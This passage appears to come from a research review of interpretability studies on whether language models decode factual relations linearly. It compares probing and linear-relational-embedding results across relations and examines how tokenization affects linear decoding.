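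### Whether the method is to blame

A low score could also mean that a linear relationship exists but the method fails to find it. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on thousands of sentences to reproduce the model's answers to questions about them, such as whether a sentence is in past, present or future tense. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's answers closely matched the model's for tense, language and truth, while an adapted LRE came close only for truth. A poor LRE score is therefore weak evidence that the model's computation is not linear.

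Their study cannot show whether this applies to a person's parents or a company's CEO, because the probe chose from at most 20 single-token answers and the questions were about sentences rather than people or companies.

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check because it uses the original relations. It fits a linear map to three quarters of each relation's facts instead of eight examples, then measures how much closer the map brings the subject's state to the correct answer's state, without requiring the top token to match. Scores were 0.62 for CEOs and 0.69 for fathers, compared with 0.94 for landmarks' countries and 0.92 for product makers. The difference between relations therefore does not depend entirely on Jacobians or exact first-token matches, although it is smaller by this measure.

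The high score for product makers suggests that a linear map can find the right type of answer even when the answer is wrong. Lu and colleagues found that models' wrong answers in highly linear relations tended to be real, plausible alternatives, such as Nike for another company's product. In less linear relations, the models more often invented a name, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for Yehudi Menuhin's father.

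Other results suggest that the maps are not specific to one relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the maps for different relations share properties. Rohweder and colleagues replaced the *W* for capitals with the *W* for largest cities and got 12 of 22 capitals right, the same number as before. With *b* alone, they got none. It seems that *b* determines which relation the model answers, while *W***s** supplies information about the subject that several relations can use.

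### Direct evidence on tokenization

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why linear decoding works. In their account, a subject's representation is a sum of vectors, one for each attribute, such as birthplace or occupation, and a small feed-forward network selects the attribute requested in the prompt. They prove that such a model can store *R* facts about each of *N* subjects using representations whose dimension grows only in proportion to *R* log *N*.

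The researchers tested the idea on five pretrained models with linear probes that predict the output vector for the answer's first token. The score is 1 if the correct token ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on. Averages ranged from 0.69 for facts about people to 0.44 for facts about films. Facts about people scored highest despite the earlier failures on people, but the answers were different. The researchers had collected the names of fathers, mothers and spouses, but filtering the data by tokenization removed all of these relations. The remaining questions about people were about attributes such as gender, religion, language and country of birth.

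The selection probably raised the average for people, but the probes' accuracy still varied by relation. On T-REx facts that the models recalled correctly, the probes ranked the correct token first for about 85% of spoken languages but only 30–40% of birthplaces. This fits the pattern of higher accuracy on relations with fewer possible answers, although languages may also appear more often in the training text.

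Ravfogel and colleagues also report the most direct evidence that tokenization itself affects linear decoding. They trained a small model on about 184,000 sentences covering 42 relations, with one token for each word, so many names had several tokens. The model learned the facts almost perfectly, and linear probes recovered 71% of the answers for subjects held out when fitting the probes. In a similar experiment where every name was a single token, however many words it had, the probes recovered over 97%.

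The second tokenizer shortened the names of both subjects and answers, so the shorter subjects alone may explain the improvement. A single-token subject has one representation that can store everything about it, while a longer name spreads the information over several words that other names may share. Training two more models, one with only the subjects split and one with only the answers split, would separate these effects. This would take little compute, since each model has about 7 million parameters. The facts would be the same in every model, so neither frequency nor the number of possible answers could explain a difference.
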